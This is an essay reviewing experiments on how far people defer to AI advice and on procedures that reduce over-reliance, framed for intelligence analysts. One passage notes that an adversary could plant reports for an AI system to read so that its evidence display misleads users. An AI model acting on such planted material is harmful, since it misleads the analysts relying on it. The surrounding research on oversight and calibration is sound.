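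The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. In the score's simplest form, someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If untrained forecasters average 0.20, an improvement of 6 to 11 per cent would lower that to between 0.188 and 0.178. The gain is modest, but there is no comparable result for ACH. The training took each person less than an hour and improved accuracy on real political events every year.

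Tournament questions had clear answers that usually arrived within months, and the forecasters had no AI assessments to consult. A trained analyst might defer less because she has a better estimate of her own, or she might defer just as much. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that agencies should bring forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together. The experimental evidence suggests that forecasting has more to contribute to that combination than ACH does.

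### What the successful methods share

Several people worked on the problem in the SWARM test and the BARD team experiment, and tournament forecasters in teams also beat those who worked alone. But the like-minded teams in the CACHE study grew more confident in a view the evidence no longer favoured, so having several people work together is not enough. The teams that improved had a source of real disagreement. SWARM's members write rival analyses, and BARD requires each person to publish her own work at every step before seeing anyone else's.

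The case for a flexible order is weaker. It rests mainly on TRACE, and BARD did well while guiding people through six steps, although they could return to earlier ones. Flexibility also has a disadvantage when an AI draft is available, because analysts can start by reading it. The evidence on dissent suggests requiring analysts to commit to a view before they see the draft, and letting them choose the order of the other steps.

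Feedback is what analysts most often lack. Forecasters in the tournaments learned how their questions turned out, and BARD's participants saw model solutions between problems. An agency can't learn the outcomes of current cases any sooner, but it could let analysts practise on old cases whose outcomes it knows. If some of those cases came with AI assessments, some right and some wrong, analysts could also find out how often they accept the wrong ones.

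## Experiments on how far people defer to AI advice

There seems to be no published figure for how often working intelligence analysts accept wrong AI assessments or reject right ones. The nearest evidence comes from officer cadets and soldiers. Experiments with the public test deference more directly, but on questions that have little to do with intelligence work.

### The West Point experiment

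*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also said that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They randomized whether the advice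 was right or wrong, too.

The table shows how often people switched.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, without explaining the discrepancy, but the ratio is similar. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference to either group. The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was. That would normally be sensible, but this experiment made the advice right or wrong at random.

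The researchers measured over-reliance on the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against the guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

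Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that unjustified distrust was much more common than over-reliance. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The paper's percentages are based on 516 trials, so they must include nearly every round with AI advice. In many of those rounds the AI would have confirmed an answer the cadet had already got right, and a cadet who kept that answer seems to count as having rejected good advice. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often cadets rejected a correction they needed.

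The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' lower rate of over-reliance, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, and they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with the public's 52 per cent. But once the researchers controlled for group, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets came from a single American academy, 72 per cent of them were men, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part.

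The participants were also cadets rather than analysts, with an average age of about 23. They could check each answer by eye within seconds, whereas an analyst can't look at a picture to see whether an attack will come from the north. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced deference.

### The nine-country survey

The 702 members of the public came from a larger survey. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. On average, people switched after 23 per cent of recommendations.

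The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People with the lowest scores switched after an estimated 20 per cent of AI recommendations, those with middling scores after 25 per cent and those with the highest after 16 per cent. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If that is right, giving analysts a short introduction to AI could make them more deferential than giving them none.

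The curve is only weak evidence for this result, which would worry agencies if true. The survey compared different people without teaching them anything. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The switching rate also combines responses to good and bad advice, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Some evidence points to better judgement. Among people who had done worst in practice, accuracy when the AI suggested a correction was about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

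### Soldiers with an AI search tool

Neither of these experiments asked participants to read reports and reach a judgement. An experiment by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, came closer. They recruited 30 German soldiers, mostly from a master's programme in intelligence, and analysed results from 29. The soldiers had half an hour to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were useful, and the rest mentioned the attack in passing or not at all.

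Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised texts and labelled names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without the AI or a time limit, and took almost four hours on average. Their answers were the standard for marking.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and the others scored 11.5. When judging how likely various claims were, such as that the gas was something other than sarin or chlorine, the soldiers with AI also came about 18 per cent closer to the experts' answers. The benefit was clearest on factual questions, such as how many people were injured. There was no significant gain on questions that called for longer arguments.

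This experiment is a reminder of what analysts would lose by ignoring AI, but it doesn't measure deference, because nobody planted wrong answers in the tool or recorded how often soldiers accepted its mistakes. It also rewarded agreement with the experts, who could be wrong. The soldiers with AI did better than the others but were no more confident. In the experiments with the public, AI made people considerably more confident, even when it was wrong. The difference may be due to the time limit, or to the tool, which directed soldiers back to the sources instead of giving them a conclusion.

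### When the AI is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. The researchers asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because the model almost always got them wrong.

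In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2 per cent with it.

The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and paid some participants for accuracy. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The share of wrong answers in the table was calculated by subtracting the other two shares from the total.

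| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 17% | 55% | 30 |
| AI, no payment | 10% | 1% | 89% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 33% | 21% | 46% | 38 |
| AI, payment | 17% | 2% | 81% | 74 |

Without payment, access to AI raised the share of wrong answers by 34 percentage points. A little under half of that increase matches the fall in declined questions, and the rest the fall in right answers, so some people must have abandoned an answer they would otherwise have got right.

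Under the payment rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. People with AI put their confidence at 74 out of 100, so given that confidence, they were right to answer almost everything. Their mistake was letting the AI make them so confident. Similarly, an analyst who would have reported that the evidence was too thin for a judgement might adopt an AI assessment and feel sure of it.

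In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. When no payment was offered, people who saw it declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, while people without AI declined 35 per cent. An analyst whose software shows her a draft automatically may be just as much at risk of deferring to it as one who asks for it.

The researchers had a good reason to use an AI that was almost always wrong. When advice is usually right, following it may be sensible delegation, which is hard to distinguish from blind acceptance. Following wrong advice brings no benefit that could explain the behaviour. But because the researchers selected questions the model would fail, the experiments can't show how much harm deference does in everyday use. Participants didn't know about this selection, so someone who had found AI reliable on other subjects had reason to trust it here. Stronger models such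 as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest question correctly. To estimate the everyday harm, researchers would need to know how often an AI is wrong on the questions people actually ask it, and how much it helps when it is right.

### When the AI is right half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured both the help and the harm from AI advice. They used reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

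In their first experiment, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own.

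The figure of 79.8 per cent probably overstates the AI's influence. Many people would have given the same wrong answer without the AI, and people who consult an AI are likely to be those who are stuck. The effect on accuracy is a fairer measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong.

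So right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. With a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people solved about 51 per cent, which was better than working alone. If they treated an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time in the same way, they would solve about 67 per cent:

0.9 × 71.0 + 0.1 × 31.5 ≈ 67.

That is far better than 46 per cent but far worse than the 90 per cent they would get by always copying the AI. Almost all of the shortfall would come from puzzles where the AI was right and people did not use its answer, mostly because they never asked for it. The example is rough, since people might consult a better AI more often. It shows that people can defer to an AI at a rate that looks alarming and still lose a lot by using it too little.

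People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers, so they seem not to have noticed how poor the advice was.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) misdescribes the finding as people relying on AI "even when they know it's wrong". In the experiments, nobody told participants in advance which answers were wrong, and those who learned after each puzzle whether they had been right rejected many more of the AI's errors. The article more credibly reports little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement. Without such monitoring, figures from real work will be hard to obtain.

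### What makes people defer more or less

None of these experiments varied how confident the AI sounded about a particular answer. That confidence did vary in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where people gave the AI's confident predictions too little weight. The aircraft experiments varied only the description of the adviser's testing. In the nine-country survey, a well-tested AI raised switching by less than 2 percentage points, mainly among people who already had a favourable view of AI. Testing made little difference to those who distrusted AI in general.

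A record of past accuracy is more informative than a description of testing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts from a 1950s American television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts each person read. Some participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch, while others had to guess how good the AI was.

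| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Final accuracy, score hidden | Final accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When the score was hidden, people switched at about the same rate whether the AI was good or terrible. On average, they assumed it was right about 60 per cent of the time. With the worst AI, this made their final answers about 5 percentage points less accurate than their first guesses. Showing the score prevented that loss because people switched less. Analysts will rarely have a score like this for live intelligence questions, so they too may rely on a general impression of how good AI is.

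A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as it improves, even though it will make fewer of them.

Time pressure made people less accurate without clearly making them more deferential. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But people consulted the AI slightly less often under pressure, and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3 per cent against 74.6). They became less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected the AI's wrong answer and solved the puzzle only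 6 per cent of the time. Urging analysts to be sceptical may therefore do little good if they have no time to work out an alternative.

Skill at the task seems to offer some protection. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, while those who got none right switched after more than 25 per cent. Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice. None of these studies tested people with years of experience in the subject they were judging, the kind of expertise an agency would hope to rely on.

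In the film experiments, payment only modestly reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in another. It raised their accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they were still far less accurate than people without AI. The stakes were only 10 cents a question, and an analyst might care more about her reputation.

Shaw and Nave got a larger effect by combining payment with immediate feedback. The share of wrong AI answers that people rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, while the share of right answers they followed rose from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent. This is the most encouraging result here because people became more selective, not more suspicious of all AI answers. Payment and feedback weren't tested separately, but feedback probably mattered a good deal, since it also shows people how often the AI is wrong. Even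 with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers.

### Rejecting good advice

Unjustified distrust can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

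The game-show experiment measures this error more clearly than the West Point study. The best AI was right 60 per cent of the time, so people could have scored 60 per cent by always taking its guess. Those who knew its score reached only 46 per cent, which was about 10 percentage points higher than their own first guesses but 14 points lower than the AI.

The likely reason is overconfidence. These participants thought their own guesses were about 60 per cent likely to be right, but only about 37 per cent were. People who believe they are as good as the AI see no reason to defer to it. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's view when moving further would make them more accurate.

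Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. Similarly, three of the soldiers who briefed on the Syrian attack had planned to use the tool's labels to find relevant articles, but gave up on the labels when they saw the tool label people as places. They may well have been right to, since the summaries did the same job better. But an analyst who stopped using an entire system over one such mistake would probably lose more than she gained.

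Many people reject AI advice by never looking at it. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and others, who offered people a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67 per cent of the time, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority chose to use it, but those who did almost always followed its verdict. A study that counted only the users would have greatly overstated how far the group as a whole deferred to the algorithm.

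The experiments' results may differ largely because some made people answer before seeing the advice. In those experiments, which used the aircraft and game-show tasks, people switched fairly rarely. They deferred much more with the film questions and the puzzles, where they could consult the AI first. The tasks differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove anything, but it suggests that recording a judgement first could protect analysts from wrong advice and also make them cling to their own wrong answers.

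People can defer too much or too little in the same task. In the game-show experiment, people who knew that their AI was right only 20 per cent of the time still switched to its guess on 14 per cent of the transcripts. With three contestants to choose from, that AI was worse than picking at random, so they would have done better on average by never switching. People whose AI was right 60 per cent of the time should have switched whenever they disagreed with it. Knowing the AI's accuracy moved both groups in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

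## Experiments on procedures that make people think before accepting AI advice

Researchers can test whether a procedure protects people from wrong AI advice by giving everyone the same advice and randomly choosing who has to follow the procedure. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with ACH. The procedure closest to a structured technique is an assumptions check that researchers tried on AI-written work in 2025.

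Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for any design that makes people stop and think before they can accept AI advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions.

### Looking for the AI's assumptions

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review work by an AI model, such as an analysis of product reviews or a summary of a news article. For each of five tasks, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and the draft it wrote based on it. In three of the tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, and carried it through to the draft. Participants judged whether the work was ready to use, did an exercise, judged it again and wrote feedback.

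One group chose a step in the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. The remaining participants did both exercises or neither. The two exercises resemble structured techniques, the first a key assumptions check and the second what-if analysis.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who asked "what if" missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. The assumptions group also rejected sound work least often, though this could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the exercise made people suspicious of everything.

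The paper's statistics conflict on whether looking for assumptions was better than no exercise. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions exercise as with no exercise, which would make the exercise harmful. Most likely, the model predicted mistakes instead of accurate feedback, because it ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results and reverses the finding that people did worse on the tasks with errors. If so, the exercise more than halved the odds of a mistake. Without a correction from the researchers, it is safer to treat the exercise as promising but unproven.

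Participants found the assumptions exercise less mentally demanding than the two exercises together. But they rated the combination most helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce missed errors. An agency that chose a procedure by asking analysts which one they found most helpful could therefore pick an ineffective one.

In separate interviews, one participant used the exercise to spot that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source document. An analyst would want to catch the same mistake in a draft assessment. However, participants could choose from a list of possible assumptions written by an AI model. If the model that drafts an assessment also lists its assumptions, it may leave out the one that matters.

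### Waiting for advice or having to ask for it

Much of the research on cognitive forcing with AI builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions.

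Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. The others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The researchers expected people to form their own view while they waited, then use the AI's explanation to test that view. The results of the three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice behind an obstacle |
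|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The procedures prevented a quarter of the cases in which people would have followed wrong advice. But when the advice was wrong, people who went through the procedures still did much worse than people with no AI.

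Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that, when its advice was correct, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if the advice appeared at once and about 67 per cent if they faced an obstacle. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also point out that the obstacles reduced reliance on correct advice. With a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of 5 when it was right, the obstacles would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been right more than 19/24 of the time, or about 79 per cent.

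Participants rated the system as more complex when it used procedures meant to make them think before accepting its advice, but they did not like it significantly less. Those who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. The share rose from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, an increase that could be due to chance. Analysts may well score high on this trait, since they chose a job that consists largely of thinking, but none of these experiments tested analysts.

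Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This matters for intelligence agencies because predicting violence is much more like their analysts' work than finding the carbohydrates in a picture is.

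### Recording a judgement first

An analyst who has already written "south" will notice that the AI's draft has "north" and can compare her own reasons with the draft's.

In *Who's Sense is This?*, Cheng and Houben (2026) argue that seeing AI insights first could lead criminal investigators to concentrate on them without checking how good they are, especially since AI can link clues into a convincing story when the chain of evidence is incomplete. Seeing a colleague's insight too early can have the same effect when people make sense of evidence together. Cheng and Houben offer no data on AI, but the argument is plausible.

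The 2021 experiment doesn't show how well answering first works by itself, since that was only one of the three obstacles. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it separately with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Radiologists who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording findings first did not lengthen the task, but the radiologists who did so considered the AI less useful.

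With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain. But the pattern fits the idea that writing down a judgement makes people more committed to it. The reluctance to consult a colleague is worrying, because an analyst who disagrees with an AI system has good reason to ask for another opinion.

Doctors who answer first can also be slow to accept corrections. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. They also reported how much they trusted the AI. When the AI's diagnosis was right and theirs was wrong, doctors with low trust kept their own 68 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. When the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs and was wrong, doctors with high trust accepted it 26 per cent of the time, and the others 8 per cent.

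These doctors were right 74 per cent of the time by themselves and the AI about 71 per cent, so they had some reason to prefer their own answers. Because every doctor answered before seeing the AI's advice, the experiment can't show how much of their reluctance to change their answers came from answering first. Still, they rejected good corrections more often than they accepted bad ones, and an agency that adopts a judgement-first procedure should expect its analysts to do the same.

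### Warnings, highlighting and missing answers

Answering first also does not prevent people from accepting bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

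About a quarter of the participants saw the plain advice. The others saw it with one of three changes:

- **Warning:** a sentence told them to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked words that the model had been less certain of as it wrote.
- **Missing answer:** the AI gave its reasoning but left out the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

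The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jar estimates, advice counts as "accepted" if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards the AI's figure, and as "good" if it would have improved the estimate.

| | Logic: accepted wrong advice | Logic: rejected right advice | Jars: accepted bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
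| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Warning | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Missing answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, all three changes reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, though the evidence for the warning was borderline. Highlighting and the missing answer also seemed to make people reject more right advice. Those increases were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule them out. If these estimates are accurate, highlighting would improve accuracy only if the AI were right in fewer than about 56 per cent of disagreements. That figure assumes that the person's own answer was right whenever the AI's was wrong, and it would be lower otherwise.

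The warning is the only change that appears to have reduced both errors on the logic questions, and Bo and colleagues consider it the most effective. It added hardly any time, but it did not clearly help on the jar task. The evidence is also weak. The researchers compared each change with plain advice on a measure that combines both errors, for both tasks and with several definitions of acceptance. Only one of those twelve comparisons was statistically significant, and one such result could easily be due to chance.

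A warning may also stop working, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unnecessary. An analyst who sees the same sentence under every AI draft will probably stop reading it within a week. The typical participant finished this experiment in under ten minutes, which is too short to show such an effect.

On the jars task, where people had to do the final calculation themselves, leaving out the answer raised the rate at which they rejected good advice from 9 to 33 per cent, using the strictest definition of rejection (not moving towards the advice at all). People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question. Many of them may have decided that working out the AI's figure wasn't worth the effort.

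Participants found the advice less helpful with any of the changes. Highlighting was the least popular, as it also made them think the advice was less accurate. None of the changes significantly affected people's final performance. On the logic questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36 per cent to 46 per cent after people saw the advice. It would have reached 62 per cent if everyone had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

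People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had decided correctly about following the AI. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones. An agency therefore can't find the cases that need a second look by asking analysts how sure they are.

### Evidence for and against each option

Cognitive forcing delays the AI's recommendation or makes it harder to use, but people still end up with one recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision-support systems stop recommending answers. Instead, the system would narrow the possibilities to a few likely ones, and the user would choose which to examine and see the evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, a program looking at a skin lesion picks out three likely diagnoses from seven and lists what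 supports and contradicts each.

For an analyst, this would be something like an ACH matrix that the AI fills in. Miller also describes a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists that is relevant to how to use one. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better.

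*From Evidence to Decision* (Le et al., 2024) tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the AI model was wrong on half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the reasons for it | 74% | 18% |
| The reasons without the recommendation | 54% | 41% |
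| Evidence for and against each price range | 53% | 24% |

Showing evidence for every option reduced agreement with the model by 21 percentage points when it was wrong and increased disagreement by about 7 points when it was right. This was one of the best trade-offs in any of these experiments. People's probability estimates were also slightly more accurate, and they took no longer. Hiding the recommendation worked much less well, apparently because people couldn't tell which price range the model's reasons supported and so ignored the reasons.

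The display did not protect people when the evidence was misleading. For one house, everything the model listed favoured a medium price, and the evidence counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who explained their choice after seeing this display chose medium, but the price was high. An adversary who planted reports for an AI system to read would be trying to produce a display like this.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit in a similar experiment. The 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and health. They could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. The table gives the average Brier score, where lower is better and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

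| | Brier score | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the version closest to Miller's proposal, in which people could request evidence, had the worst score. Only 57 of the 91 people in that version requested it every time. When participants explained how they had decided, those with no AI mentioned about three facts on average, and those who could request evidence mentioned between one and two. The display was meant to make people think, but it seems to have replaced some of their own thinking. Kornowicz did not report how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice.

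The two experiments may disagree partly because their AI models differed in accuracy. The house-price model was wrong half the time. If people had always chosen the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, the gain and the loss from showing evidence would cancel out for a model that was right about 76 per cent of the time. The true break-even point must be lower, because people chose among three price ranges and could replace one wrong answer with another. The income model was right about 75 per cent of the time, so even the favourable house-price result gives little reason to expect a gain with that model. The tasks also differed, and Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start instead of making people ask for it.

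### AI devil's advocates

In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added a devil's advocate, based on a language model, to groups making decisions with AI advice. It challenged the AI's recommendation in some groups and the majority's opinion in others. The versions that argued against the AI showed some promise in helping groups rely on its advice more appropriately. The devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel much harder, and people preferred one that could reply to them.

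Srinivasan and Thomason used counter-arguments more selectively. When a participant's trust in the AI was high, their system explained why its answer might be wrong, and when trust was low, it explained why the answer might be right. They tested this on doctors making diagnoses and on members of the public answering science questions. At best, the explanations reduced the two kinds of error, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by a combined 38 per cent and improved accuracy by 20 per cent. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but pauses did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

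This is better than a general instruction to be sceptical, because it pushes people in different directions according to the mistake they are likely to make. It would be hard to copy in an intelligence agency, though. Participants learned the right answer after each of 30 problems, so their trust depended partly on how well the AI was performing. Without that feedback, an analyst's trust might depend mostly on how well the system writes. The method also requires measuring how much she trusts the system. The researchers could not estimate trust accurately from people's behaviour alone, so they had to ask participants after every question.

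An AI devil's advocate objects because it was told to, so it may persuade people less than a colleague who really disagrees. If it uses the same model and reports as the original draft, it may also miss what the draft missed. But it can object to every draft in seconds, and few offices can spare an analyst to do that.

### Signals that only call for attention

A system can also point out that a decision matters and leave it to the user. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them titled masters. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). Players also played games without help.

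Players chose better moves with either signal than without one. The action signal helped more on the move it was given for, because it gave them the answer. But on the moves after an action signal, when players had no help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. One player admitted becoming lazy and following the signals without calculating. After an attention signal, players thought harder and their later moves improved too.

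For expert players, attention signals gave more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less because they often needed to be told what to do.

The chess advice was extremely accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how often players would have accepted bad moves. An attention signal doesn't recommend a move, so players have none to accept. But they sometimes fail to find the right answer that the AI could have given them, which has the same effect as rejecting good advice. A false signal wastes a player's time, and a missing signal makes a critical moment seem safe.

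The equivalent for an analyst might be a note that two reports contradict each other, or that a conclusion depends on a single source, without any indication of where the attack will come from. But nobody can reliably identify the critical points in a set of intelligence reports the way a chess program can calculate the critical moments in a game.

### How closely these tasks resemble intelligence work

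Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that research on over-reliance has mostly used tasks with clear standards for a right answer, whereas a language model's output can be partly right. An AI assessment might name the right border but the wrong month, or reach a true conclusion from a forged document. An analyst would then have to decide which parts to accept, but most of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a single answer. The review of AI-written plans came closer to the analyst's task because participants had to look for faults in long documents, though the researchers knew what the faults were.

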